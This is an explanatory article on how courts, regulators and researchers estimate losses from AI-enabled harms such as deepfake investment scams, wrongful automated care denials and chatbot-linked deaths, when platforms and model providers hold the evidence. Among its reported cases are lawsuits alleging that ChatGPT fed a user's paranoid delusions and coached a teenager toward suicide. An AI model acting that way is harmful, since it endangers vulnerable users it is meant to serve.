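# Estimating losses from AI-enabled harm when platforms and model providers hold the evidence

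## The losses, the records and who holds them

An AI-enabled harm is a loss of money, work, privacy or health that a person suffers because someone used an AI system against them, or because an AI system made a mistake about them. Estimating the loss means putting a defensible figure on it, either for one person or for everyone hit in the same way. Courts need such figures to award compensation, regulators need them to decide how much a company should give back, and researchers need them to distinguish large problems from those that merely get a lot of attention. The arithmetic is mostly easy, but estimation is hard because an intermediary holds the numbers. An intermediary is a company whose system stands between the harmful act and the person harmed, such as a social media platform, the provider of an AI model or a vendor of software that scores job applicants. It may also have to pay for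 the loss.

### What one victim could prove

The Guardian's *Deepfakes, cash and crypto* (2025) describes the case of Mark (a pseudonym), a franchise manager in his thirties from the east of England. He watched a deepfake video in which the broadcaster Ben Fogle appeared to recommend a cryptocurrency site. Mark typed in his details, agreed to a £250 starting payment and took calls from an "adviser" in Tbilisi, Georgia. Within a month he had handed over £27,000, a year's salary.

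Mark can prove the bank transfers but very little about the advertisement. *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* (Stocks, Mannering and colleagues, 2025) puts his loss at "at least" £25,000. It reports that he saw the promotions in his Google News feed, while Fogle's public warning concerned Facebook, which leaves some doubt about the platform. Fogle hired lawyers to trace the advertisements, but he said they failed because the fraudsters had targeted selected users. Neither Mark nor Fogle, whose face the fraudsters used, could establish who paid for the advertisement, how many people saw it or which tool made the video.

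The number of other victims is public only because an anonymous source gave Swedish Television 1.9 terabytes of the fraudsters' files. The managers in Tbilisi had recorded $35.3 million from more than 6,179 "clients", according to the European Press Prize account of the leak.

Most claimants have no leak to rely on and have to ask the companies for evidence. In a lawsuit they do so through discovery, the stage in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. They mostly ask for logs, the records an intermediary's system keeps of its own use, such as the prompts people typed, the outputs they received, the advertisements each account saw, the scores the software gave, and the times of all these.

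### The loss identity

Any total of this kind breaks into four factors:

**total loss = number of people exposed × share harmed × average loss per person harmed × attributable share**

The attributable share is the part of the loss that would not have occurred without a given cause, such as a deepfake. Write N for the people exposed, V for those harmed, T for everything they lost and A for the part of T due to the cause. Then N × (V/N) × (T/V) × (A/T) = A. This identity is always true because everything cancels, so it proves nothing by itself. It is useful because an estimator who uses it has to name the missing numbers and measure each one over the group left by the previous factor.

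It is easy to apply a conversion rate to the wrong group of people. The larger of the two leaked operations, the "Sapphire Network", took $247 million from 27,000 victims between 2021 and 2024, or about $9,150 each, according to Qurium, a Swedish digital-forensics organisation. Qurium's *The Milking* reports that one in 14 people who registered made a first deposit. If that rate held for all four years, some 380,000 people registered. The rate covers only people who registered, not everyone who saw the advertisements. If ten million people had seen them (an invented figure), applying the rate to that audience would give over 700,000 victims, more than 25 times too many.

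Only the platform can count how many people were exposed to a scam. Outsiders can search Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta controls what is in it. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names Japanese users searched to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what looked fraudulent. Internal documents said the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". A Meta spokesperson said the removals were genuine enforcement (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Both accounts can be right, because the removals took down fraudulent advertisements but also meant that anyone who later sampled the library with the obvious keywords would underestimate how many remained.

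Internal counts can also measure the wrong thing. Santa Clara County, California, which sued Meta in May 2026, alleges that the company carries roughly 15 billion scam advertisements a day, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. That exceeds the world's population, so it must be the number of times the ads were shown. Working out how many people saw them requires account-level records.

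Estimating the share of viewers harmed requires joining the platform's list of who saw the advertisement to the banks' list of who paid, and usually no one has both. Lloyds, a British bank, told American Banker that 68% of the frauds its customers report start on Meta's platforms, but that figure doesn't show what fraction of viewers lost money. Meta told The Guardian that it had started a programme through which banks report scams to it, which would give Meta some of the banks' information to join to its own.

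**Average loss.** Victims and their banks observe losses directly, so this is the easiest of the four to estimate, but the average depends heavily on which victims are included. The Tbilisi takings average about £4,400 per victim. Mark lost six times that, and the largest single loss reporters found was £162,000. Lawyers for a British group action against Meta put their clients' average at £63,000. The schemes differ, but people who join a lawsuit have generally lost enough to make it worth the trouble, so multiplying their average by the number of all victims would inflate the total.

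Nobody can observe the **attributable share** of a loss, because it depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened without the harmful conduct. Victims of the Tbilisi operation often named the deepfakes as their reason for going ahead. Yet the video led Mark only to a £250 payment, and the call handlers got the rest. Two banks blocked his attempts to send £12,000, and his "adviser" then steered him to a new account elsewhere. The platform may also have done more than carry the advertisement. In a class action described in MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026), three users allege that Meta's generative AI tools produced hundreds of variations of scam advertisements. Checking that claim, and finding out which variations drew in which victims, would again depend on Meta's logs.

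### Six kinds of harm, by the records they leave

The missing factor changes with the type of harm.

| Harm | What the injured person usually has | What the intermediary has | Hardest factor from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Bank transfers, messages, perhaps a screenshot | Who saw the advertisement, who paid for it, which account made the voice or video | Number exposed |
| Wrongful automated decision | A refusal letter | Inputs, scores, cut-offs, everyone else's results | Share harmed: how many refusals were wrong |
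| Algorithmic overcharging | A receipt | Prices offered to others, the software's recommendations | Average loss, since it depends on a price nobody paid |
| Copying of works | The work, and copies coaxed out of the model | Training data, outputs sent to other users | Number of copies made and delivered |
| Privacy breach | A notice, if the company sends one | Access records, the list of data taken | Average loss, often with no money involved |
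| Psychological or physical injury | Medical records, a device, fragments of chat | Full conversation or sensor history | Attributable share |

Some frauds leave even fewer records than Mark's did. WTKS's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026) describes a mother who paid $5,400 after criminals cloned her daughter's voice. A phone call involves no advertisement, so there is no platform to ask for records, and it may be impossible to identify the provider of the cloning tool.

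Automated decisions create the reverse problem, because the person knows which company refused them but cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) discusses a suit by the estate of Gene Lokken against UnitedHealth, an American insurer, over software called nH Predict. The plaintiffs say the software overrode doctors on whether elderly patients should get care after leaving hospital, while UnitedHealth says the software only guided the doctors. Public reporting puts the error rate near 90%, but many of these patients die before they can contest a refusal, or do not know how to. A rate calculated from contested refusals may not hold for the rest, and only the insurer can check.

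In copying cases, harm is counted per work rather than per person. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, queried the chatbot until it reproduced passages from Times articles. This proves that the model can reproduce them, and OpenAI's logs record how often it did so for ordinary users. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that a judge ordered the company to produce 20 million of these logs with identifying details removed.

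Injury cases depend on a single chat history, which is often private. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* that Soelberg had posted hours of video of his chats, that the public chats contain no specific discussion of killing her, and that, according to the estate, OpenAI declined to provide the rest. Even a full history does not end the dispute. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT coached him. Citing the full chat history, OpenAI responds that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The logs can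 establish what the chatbot wrote, but not what Raine would have done without it.

### The privatization of proof

Cen and colleagues have a name for the general pattern. Proof becomes private when control over it falls to a company that can demand a justification for access while keeping the justification out of reach. They trace this to seven asymmetries between the company and the person challenging it:

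1. **Model.** The company can run its system on any input. An outsider can at best query the current public version, which may have changed since the harm.
2. **Data.** This covers training data, human feedback and test sets, all expensive to gather.
3. **Documentation.** Design decisions are hard to infer from outside, so companies guard these papers closely.
4. **Logs.** These are the main evidence of how people used the system and what it did to them. For a loss figure they usually matter most, since they bear on both the number exposed and the share harmed.
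5. **Expertise.** A claimant needs it to frame a narrow request and to rebut technical claims that a judge might otherwise accept.
6. **Compute.** Rerunning or retraining a model takes a lot of processing power.
7. **Infrastructure.** The company already has the tools for searching and testing at scale.

Expertise, compute and infrastructure get less attention than the others, and the Times case illustrates why they should get more. OpenAI let the publishers' lawyers search its training data on two virtual machines. The publishers formally had access to the data the whole time, but after their lawyers had spent over 150 hours on the search, all the lawyers' programs and results on one machine disappeared. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the publishers had used the machines.

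When a claimant asks for records, the company replies that the claimant has not shown a need for them and that they are confidential anyway. But the claimant cannot show that need without knowing something about how the system behaved, and that information is in the records. US federal courts allow discovery of material that is relevant and proportionate to the case, so a company can object to a request on either ground.

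Cen and colleagues found 24 criminal proceedings in which defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates whose DNA is in a mixed sample. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In one, a California court reasoned in 2015 that published descriptions of the method were enough. A New Jersey court ordered disclosure in 2021. The defence there could point to an audit of FST, a different program built on the same method, which had found an undocumented design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. The defence had this evidence because an earlier court had opened FST's code.

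This is good evidence that the circle exists but weak evidence of how often it decides an AI case. The count covers only one program, in a setting where liberty was at stake and nobody was computing damages. The researchers chose the other cases as illustrations, and they grant that one-sided evidence is an old problem. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, also objects in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts "need not always pierce the black box". If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. She is right about fault, but a court can't infer the size of a loss spread over thousands of strangers this way, because one accident doesn't show how many others there were.

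Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, good documentation and enough compute for systematic tests might make up for limited access to the model. They also propose a three-part test for judges who must decide disputes over access.

### Why intermediaries resist

The most serious reason to withhold the logs is that they contain other people's conversations. Each of the 20 million ChatGPT logs was a complete conversation, and OpenAI compared handing them over to letting someone eavesdrop on a whole talk instead of a five-second fragment, according to PPC Land. Most of those users had nothing to do with the Times. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI has used such conversations as training data, which weakens the objection a little, though giving them to an opponent in court exposes users in a new way. Courts do not treat users' privacy as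 absolute. In December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of ChatGPT's conversations with the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over OpenAI's objection (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

Companies may also withhold information to protect trade secrets, as Meta has said it does with the mix of data behind its Llama 2 model. Platforms have another reason to keep fraud-filter thresholds secret, because scammers who know them can avoid detection. Answering legal requests can also be expensive. At one point in the Times case, OpenAI faced nearly 500 million requests to admit or deny a fact.

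Companies also fear how claimants will use a large number. A platform that discloses how many people saw a fraudulent advertisement supplies the biggest factor in the identity, while the share harmed and the attributable share may still be guesses. The worry is reasonable because the sums at stake are large. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes a trial over a 2019 collision involving Autopilot, the carmaker's driver-assistance system. The trial ended in a $243 million verdict against Tesla, and the plaintiffs' lawyer said he would ask the next jury for more than $1 billion.

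That trial is also the best argument against withholding records. Tesla had said it did not have the recording of what the car's cameras detected. A hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered it from a chip in the wreck, and Tesla then acknowledged that a copy had been on its servers all along. The judge did not find sufficient evidence that the failure to produce it was intentional, and Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the recording helped the company because it proved the driver had time to react. A person familiar with the company's thinking believed the dispute over the missing data had significantly influenced the verdict.

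## Deciding what the figure must measure and how exact it must be

About $43 million of the $243 million verdict against Tesla was compensation. The other $200 million was punitive damages, which a jury can add to punish a defendant and discourage others. Evidence for one part would not have supported the other, so an expert has to know which kind of payment the figure is for before estimating it.

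### Five remedies and the records behind them

A remedy is what a court or agency can order once it has found a wrong. Five common remedies involve money, and each requires calculating a different quantity.

| Remedy | Quantity to calculate | Records needed | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Damages**: money to make good a claimant's loss | The gap between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the harmful conduct | Payments, wages or bills, plus evidence about the counterfactual | Claimants for their own payments, the intermediary for exposure and other victims |
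| **Restitution**: return of money or property to the people who lost it | What passed from each victim to the wrongdoer | Transfers matched to names | Victims, banks and the wrongdoer |
| **Disgorgement**: surrender of the wrongdoer's gain | Profit from the wrongful conduct | Revenue from that conduct and the costs of earning it | The company that made the gain |
| **Statutory damages**: a sum per violation or per work, fixed by law | Number of violations or works, times the sum | A count | Claimants for works, the intermediary for messages sent or people affected |
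| **Civil penalties**: money paid to the state | Usually a sum for each violation, up to a maximum | A count, plus evidence of how serious the conduct was | The intermediary, though a regulator can often demand them |

Choosing a different remedy can make a missing record unnecessary. Suppose fraudsters pay a platform £1 million for advertisements and take £5 million from people who see them. A lawyer claiming damages for all the victims needs both the platform's list of viewers and the banks' list of payers. A regulator seeking disgorgement from the platform needs only the billing records for the fraudsters' advertising account, which the platform keeps. Statutory damages remove the need to estimate the average loss, but somebody still has to count the violations.

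The platform's £1 million in revenue understates the victims' £5 million in losses. Even if the platform gave up all of that revenue, victims would get back 20p in the pound. It would probably give up less, because disgorgement normally covers profit and the platform would subtract its costs, which only it can document. Revenue can also overstate losses. A vendor of hiring software earns a fee on every applicant it scores, including those it scores correctly, so its total revenue could far exceed what the wrongly rejected applicants lost. Someone then has to work out which fees came from the violation.

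### What US agencies can recover

Public agencies can't always choose the remedy that suits the records they have. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, used to get money from first-time offenders mostly through section 13(b) of its founding statute, which authorises injunctions. In April 2021 the Supreme Court held that section 13(b) does not allow restitution or disgorgement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The agency now has to use sections 5 and 19. Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains that it must first obtain an order against the company in administrative proceedings, unless the company broke one of the FTC's formal trade rules. Money under section 19 has to redress consumers' injury, so the FTC needs some measure of what consumers lost, even when it can show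 that the company gained a lot.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, has more latitude. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed it to seek disgorgement if the award does not exceed the wrongdoer's net profits and is "awarded for victims". The Court restated both limits when it took up *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). After *Liu*, appeals courts disagreed about whether someone who had lost no money could be a victim.

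Ongkaruck Sripetch ran a series of penny-stock frauds. The SEC sought over $4.1 million from him, and he replied that it had no evidence his investors had lost anything, according to Katten's *The Supreme Court Rejects Further Limits on SEC Disgorgement*. On June 4, 2026, all nine Supreme Court justices ruled against him. The Daily Record's *Supreme Court backs SEC in fight over 'disgorgement' power* (2026) reports that he must repay over $3 million. The Court reasoned that disgorgement concerns the defendant's unjust gain, and that a person can profit by violating someone's legal rights without costing them money.

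In an SEC case, then, an estimator can work from the defendant's own accounts, with no data on victims' losses. Disgorgement and interest came to $10.8 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). But the ruling is narrow. Campbell, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement*, point out that the Court did not decide whether Congress had removed *Liu*'s two limits when it amended the law in 2021. If Congress did remove them, defendants can argue that disgorgement has become a penalty and that they are entitled to a jury. Sripetch had also conceded that he invaded his investors' rights, so the ruling leaves open whether the SEC can get disgorgement for technical breaches.

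The SEC must also show that the gain came "as a result of" the violation. This is easy when all of a fraudster's income comes from fraud. It would be harder with a company that sells many advertisements or model queries, most of them lawful, because separating the unlawful income requires the company's records.

Civil penalties avoid questions about loss and gain, but in *Jarkesy* (2024), as Bracewell notes, the Court stopped the SEC from imposing them in its own administrative proceedings.

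### Proving harm and estimating its size

Whatever the remedy, a claimant rarely has data good enough for an exact figure. American courts settled long ago how much the lack of one matters, in antitrust cases where the defendants' own conduct had made exact measurement impossible.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Story Parchment Company v. Paterson Parchment Paper Company* (1931). Story Parchment, a new maker of parchment paper, accused three established firms of conspiring to drive it out of business by selling at prices too low for a fair profit, and eventually below cost. A jury awarded $65,000, which the trial judge tripled, as US antitrust law provides. An appeals court overturned the award as speculative, reasoning that nobody could know what prices would have been without the conspiracy.

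The Supreme Court reversed. It distinguished the fact of damage, which a claimant has to prove, from the amount, which a jury can estimate by "just and reasonable inference". The rule against uncertain damages applies to losses that may not have come from the wrong at all, so it does not cover losses that certainly did but are hard to measure. A wrongdoer who has made precise measurement impossible cannot object that the estimate is imprecise.

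Story Parchment still had to bring evidence, so it showed the prices it received before and after the price cutting. The trial judge told the jurors to count the difference only if they were satisfied that the old prices were reasonable and would have lasted without the unlawful acts.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946) applied the rule to a cinema. Film distributors and rival theatres in Chicago had arranged releases so that the Jackson Park Theatre got films only after its competitors had shown them. Its owners estimated their loss in two ways:

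- **Against a competitor.** The Maryland Theatre was about the same size, with a worse location and equipment, but it got films a week earlier. Over five years it took in $115,982 more than the Jackson Park, after film rental.
- **Against the past.** The Jackson Park's own receipts over the same five years were $125,659 lower than in the preceding period, when it could still get some films that nobody nearby had shown.

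The jury awarded the $120,000 that the owners had asked for. The appeals court objected that neither comparison showed what the theatre would have earned in a free market, since the Maryland was also operating under the conspiracy. The Supreme Court accepted both comparisons as evidence of damage and restored the award. It reasoned that otherwise a wrongdoer would do best by making the wrong so complete that nobody could measure it. The Court added that judges had long applied the same principle outside antitrust, to ship collisions and to goods that a wrongdoer had mixed with someone else's.

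The two estimates differ by about 8%, which is reassuring, though agreement between them does not rule out an error that both share.

### Where estimation becomes speculation

In *Bigelow*, the Court wrote that a jury may not rely on "speculation or guesswork" even when the defendant is to blame for the missing data. It has to use relevant data. In practice, an estimate starts from observed data, such as a rival's receipts, and includes a reason for thinking them comparable, so that the other side's expert can check both. The deposit rate in the Sapphire Network's leaked records meets that standard, but multiplying it by an invented audience size would be guesswork.

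Justice Felix Frankfurter's dissent in *Bigelow* matters a good deal for AI cases. He accepted the distinction between the fact of damage and its amount but thought the majority had misapplied it. He argued that each distributor, acting alone and lawfully, might have favoured its own theatres anyway. If so, the conspiracy had caused the Jackson Park no loss, and its owners had proved a wrong to the public but no injury to themselves.

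So the counterfactual can determine whether there was any harm, as well as how much. Mark, who sent £27,000 to a sham investment firm, can easily show that he lost money. It is harder for a patient refused care after an insurer used nH Predict to show harm, because a doctor working without the software might also have refused. Most of the evidence on that question is in the insurer's files, and the tolerant rule about amounts doesn't apply until the patient has answered it.

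Claims on behalf of thousands of people are harder because whether each person was harmed is a question of fact, but the share harmed is also a factor in calculating the total. A claimant's lawyer will want to treat that share as part of the amount, while the company's lawyer will want proof that each person was harmed. Neither *Story Parchment* nor *Bigelow* settles this, since each involved a single business.

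### The European power to estimate

The EU wrote a similar rule into its Antitrust Damages Directive of 2014. Under Article 17(1), once a claimant has proved some harm, national courts must have the power to estimate the amount if the available evidence makes a precise figure "practically impossible or excessively difficult" to reach. The directive also forbids rules on proof that make the right to damages unusable.

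A court can still estimate a claimant's loss after the defendant has opened its files. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that such access does not by itself rule out an estimate, in answer to a Spanish court in *Tráficos Manuel Ferrer*, a case about a cartel of truck makers. The truck maker had let the claimant see the data behind its expert's report, which concluded that there was no harm to compensate. The Court's *Actions for damages for infringements of the competition law provisions* (2026) describes the case. The Court also held that a judge should not rescue claimants whose difficulty comes from their own inactivity, for example if they never used their right to ask for evidence. Claimants who want a judicial estimate should therefore ask for the logs first and keep a record of any refusals.

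A claimant needs much less proof to get evidence disclosed than to win the case. In *Meliá Hotels International* (January 2026), the Court of Justice held that before a judge orders a company to disclose evidence, the claimant must convince the judge that it is "reasonably acceptable" to assume an infringement, harm and a causal link between them. The claimant does not have to show that its case is more likely than not to succeed. One reason the Court gave was that the opposing party or third parties often hold all the evidence.

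The Directive covers only claims for damages over breaches of competition law. It could help customers whose suppliers fixed prices through shared pricing software, but not the victim of a deepfake or the family of someone a chatbot harmed. Those victims and families depend on whatever power to estimate losses their national law gives the judge.

### Estimates in criminal cases

Criminal courts work with approximate figures too. Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, the recommended punishment for fraud rises with the loss, and the judge "need only make a reasonable estimate of the loss". The judge may, for example, multiply the approximate number of victims by the average loss to each. If there was a loss but nobody can reasonably determine it, the judge uses the offender's gain instead. However, the sentencing figure can include money the offender intended to take but never got, so a researcher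 should not treat it as a measure of what victims lost.

Restitution in a criminal case needs more detail, because the money goes to particular people. Prosecutors must prove the victims' losses on the balance of probabilities. Appeals courts do not require exact figures. In *United States v. Gushlak* (2013), a stock fraud case, the federal appeals court in New York accepted a reasonable approximation supported by a sound method. But under the Mandatory Victims Restitution Act of 1996, a judge can decline to order restitution for a property crime if there are so many victims that it would be impracticable. Frauds that spread through advertising platforms are especially likely to have that many victims.

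### When liability should exceed the loss

So far the aim has been to match the payment to a loss or a gain. Economists give a reason for going higher. Suppose a firm causes $10 million of harm, and a claim for it succeeds one time in four. If the firm pays $10 million whenever it loses, its expected cost is $2.5 million, and a precaution costing $3 million that would prevent all the harm looks like a waste of money. To make the firm bear the full expected cost, liability has to be $40 million, because a quarter of $40 million is $10 million. In general, liability should equal the harm divided by the probability that the firm has to pay:

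**liability = harm ÷ probability of paying**

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made this the basis for punitive damages in a 1998 article. Spier and Van Loo (2025) apply the idea to platforms in *Foundations for Platform Liability*. They argue that awards above compensation will often be appropriate because many victims don't know who caused their loss, or even that they have suffered one, and others can't afford to sue. Missing evidence also lowers the chance of a successful claim. If a company's failure to keep logs cuts that chance from one in four to one in eight, the required liability doubles from $40 million to $80 million, so the company gains nothing by not keeping them.

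The tripling of antitrust damages is a crude version of this formula, exactly right when one claim in three succeeds. Other multipliers run into a constitutional limit. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. Liability of $40 million for $10 million of harm is well within that limit, because the $30 million punitive part is three times the compensation. But if only one claim in twenty succeeds, the formula gives $200 million, and the punitive part is nineteen times the compensation.

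A bigger difficulty is that nobody observes the probability. It depends on how many victims never sued, which is often what the intermediary's records would show. Suppose a court assumes one in four when the truth is one in two. The firm's expected cost is then $20 million for $10 million of harm. If its service earns $15 million, the firm will close it, although the service was worth more than the harm it did, and users will lose its benefits. Courts can also count the same victims twice. If an expert has already estimated the losses of all victims, including those who never came forward, a multiplier would charge the firm for the missing claimants again.

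Spier and Van Loo's proposal can set damages below the harm to avoid overdeterrence. In their example, a bad actor's content is worth 15 to users, brings the platform 10 in revenue and does 40 of harm to others. The platform should remove it, because the harm exceeds the combined benefit of 25. If the revenue were 30, the benefits would total 45 and the content should stay, but a platform that had to pay 40 in damages would remove it. Setting damages at the harm minus the users' benefit, 40 − 15 = 25, leads the platform to remove the content when it earns 10 and keep it when it earns 30.

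This gives platforms the right incentives, but it leaves the victims 15 short. It also requires estimating the content's value to users, and the platform has both the best data on that value and a motive to exaggerate it. The adjustment hardly matters for an advertisement that exists only to steal, because its benefit to users is close to zero, but it matters much more for something like a voice-cloning tool, which has many honest users.

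Two studies offer some evidence on whether liability drives useful products away. Spier and Van Loo cite W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, who found that American manufacturers spent more on research as their liability risk rose from low to moderate, but less when it was high. In a study of medical devices, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that caps on damages for pain and suffering were associated with fewer new patents. Spier and Van Loo conclude that liability may increase innovation overall. That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary compensation, but neither study covered online platforms, and a large multiplier would move a firm towards the high-risk range where Viscusi and Moore found lower research spending.

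## First estimates without the intermediary's records

A claimant usually needs a rough estimate of losses before anyone opens the intermediary's files. A judge deciding on a request for logs will want to know whether the case is big enough to justify producing them, and a regulator has to choose which company to investigate. Outsiders can estimate losses in several ways, but each misses different victims, so two careful estimates can differ widely.

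### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online crime. In April 2026 the FBI published its first separate count of AI-related complaints, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of these complaints for 2025, with losses of $893,346,472. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds that year, with losses of $20.877 billion.

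AI losses were 4.3% of all losses and averaged about $39,900 per AI complaint, nearly twice the $20,699 mean for all complaints. Most of that difference comes from the mix of crimes, so it doesn't show that AI doubles what a victim loses. Investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, made up 19% of the AI complaints but only 7% of all complaints. They account for $632 million of the AI losses, or about $145,000 per complaint. The remaining AI complaints average about $14,500.

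The FBI applies the AI label when a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This can include complaints that mention AI when none was used, and it misses victims who never noticed the AI. In business email compromise, criminals pose by email as a company's boss or supplier and ask for a payment. Only 135 of 24,768 such complaints mentioned AI, and they covered $30 million of the $3.05 billion lost. An email written by a chatbot looks like any other email, whereas someone who saw a deepfake of a celebrity can at least find out later that the celebrity never made the video.

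The label also covers scams that would have worked without AI. If Mark, the British victim who saw a deepfake of Ben Fogle, had complained to the FBI and mentioned the video, the FBI would have counted his whole £27,000, including the money that call handlers later persuaded him to send. Separating AI's effect from the rest of the scam comes at a later stage. A complaint about a fake "AI trading" fund could also qualify, even if the fraudsters had used no AI.

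Many victims of investment fraud probably don't realise that AI was involved. The FBI infers this from the gap between AI-related investment losses ($632 million) and all investment losses (over $8 billion), but the gap doesn't prove it, because some of the $8 billion must have gone to fraudsters who didn't use AI. The $893 million is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the losses that AI caused.

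### A forecast of $40 billion

People often quote a much larger figure for AI fraud, $40 billion a year in the United States by 2027. It comes from the consultancy Deloitte, which predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to grow to that level from $12.3 billion in 2023. Tech Brew's *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts* (June 2024) covered the prediction.

Deloitte's staff scored each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's data for how much generative AI might help the fraudsters. They then assumed growth rates for the different types under conservative, base and aggressive adoption of AI, relying on past trends and the judgement of Deloitte's fraud specialists. Deloitte's description of the method leaves out the scores and growth rates, so nobody else can rerun the calculation.

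Deloitte's $40 billion forecast starts from $12.3 billion, which is close to the $12.5 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2023 for all internet crime, with or without AI. Quoting the $40 billion as the cost of AI fraud is a mistake because it is a forecast of the same broad total.

Deloitte's forecast of total losses has been fairly accurate so far. Its annual growth rate of 32% would have produced losses of $16.2 billion in 2024 and $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion. (Growth of 32% only gets to about $37 billion by 2027, so reaching $40 billion would take 34%.) But this doesn't show that AI was responsible. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or 44% a year, and for most of that time few criminals had good generative AI tools. Extending that trend, with no assumptions about AI, would have given a higher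 forecast than Deloitte's.

Deloitte's figure for email is easier to test. Deloitte estimated that losses from AI email fraud could reach $11.5 billion by 2027 if criminals adopted AI aggressively. Reported losses from business email compromise were about $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Even if AI had written all of the 2025 emails, reported losses would have to nearly quadruple in two years to reach that figure.

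The choice of database also matters. In a separate forecast, Deloitte used complaints to the FTC about scams in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. It projected that losses would grow from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, about 16% a year, half the rate in the AI forecast.

### People who never complain

Most fraud victims tell nobody but family and friends. The standard correction is simple:

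**actual losses = reported losses ÷ reporting rate**

If victims report a tenth of the money they lose, the actual loss is ten times the reported loss, but the reporting rate is hard to find. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) takes its rates from a study by the economist Devesh Raval, who used records from nine FTC cases against companies to check how many of the affected customers had complained. He found that 2.0% had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. This method therefore still depends on customer records that came out in earlier cases.

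The FTC applied those rates to the losses reported for 2024 in Consumer Sentinel, a database that pools fraud reports from several agencies:

- **Losses under $1,000.** Victims reported $154 million. Dividing by 2.0% gives $7.7 billion.
- **Losses of $1,000 to $10,000.** Victims reported $791 million. Dividing by 6.7% gives $11.8 billion.
- **Losses of $10,000 or more.** Victims reported $11.8 billion. Dividing by 6.7% gives about $176 billion.

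The sum is $195.9 billion, the FTC's high estimate. For its low estimate, the FTC assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported it, which leaves the $11.8 billion unchanged and lowers the total to $31.3 billion.

Nobody has measured the rate that causes this sixfold difference, because none of the nine cases had an average loss as high as $10,000. Losses of that size make up 93% of the money reported to Sentinel. Keeping the two smaller groups fixed and changing only this rate gives the following totals:

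| Share of losses of $10,000 or more that victims report | Total US fraud losses, 2024 |
|---|---|
| 100% (FTC low estimate) | $31 billion |
| 50% | $43 billion |
| 25% | $67 billion |
| 10% | $138 billion |
| 6.7% (FTC high estimate) | $196 billion |

The low estimate is almost certainly too low, since some people who lose their savings are too ashamed to tell anyone. The high estimate is probably too high, because someone who lost $200,000 has more reason to complain than someone who lost $2,000. But actual losses might be even higher, because complaints help the FTC decide which companies to pursue, so customers of the nine companies may have complained more than most victims do.

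These totals are for all fraud. Applying the FBI's 4.3% share to them gives $1.3 billion to $8.4 billion for scams that involve AI. The calculation combines data from 2024 and 2025, and assumes that AI is as common in unreported fraud as in reported fraud and that every victim notices the AI. If only one in five did (an invented rate), the range would be $6.7 billion to $42 billion. Both ranges include money the victims would have lost even without AI.

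Adding the FBI's and FTC's totals would also be wrong. The FTC's Sentinel database receives part of the FBI's IC3 data, so the sum would count some victims twice.

### Asking a sample of the public

A survey can find victims who never complained. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics added questions about fraud to its national crime survey in late 2017. It estimated that 3.0 million adults had been victims in the previous year and that only 14% of them had told the police. They had lost $1,090 each on average, or more than $3.2 billion in total.

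BJS expected its fraud survey to find that about 12% of adults were victims, but it found about 1.2%. Langton, Krebs and colleagues tried to work out why by comparing the survey with 14 other sources of fraud data, whose rates ran from under 0.1% to 21% (*Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey*, 2023). Much of the variation comes from differences in the questions. BJS asked whether people had paid to get a job or a business opportunity, had been "tricked or lied to", and had not got all their money back. An FTC survey asked whether they had paid for a business opportunity and made less than half of what they had been led to expect. Someone who bought an honest franchise and ran it badly might answer yes to the FTC question. Langton and colleagues could not establish which survey was more accurate.

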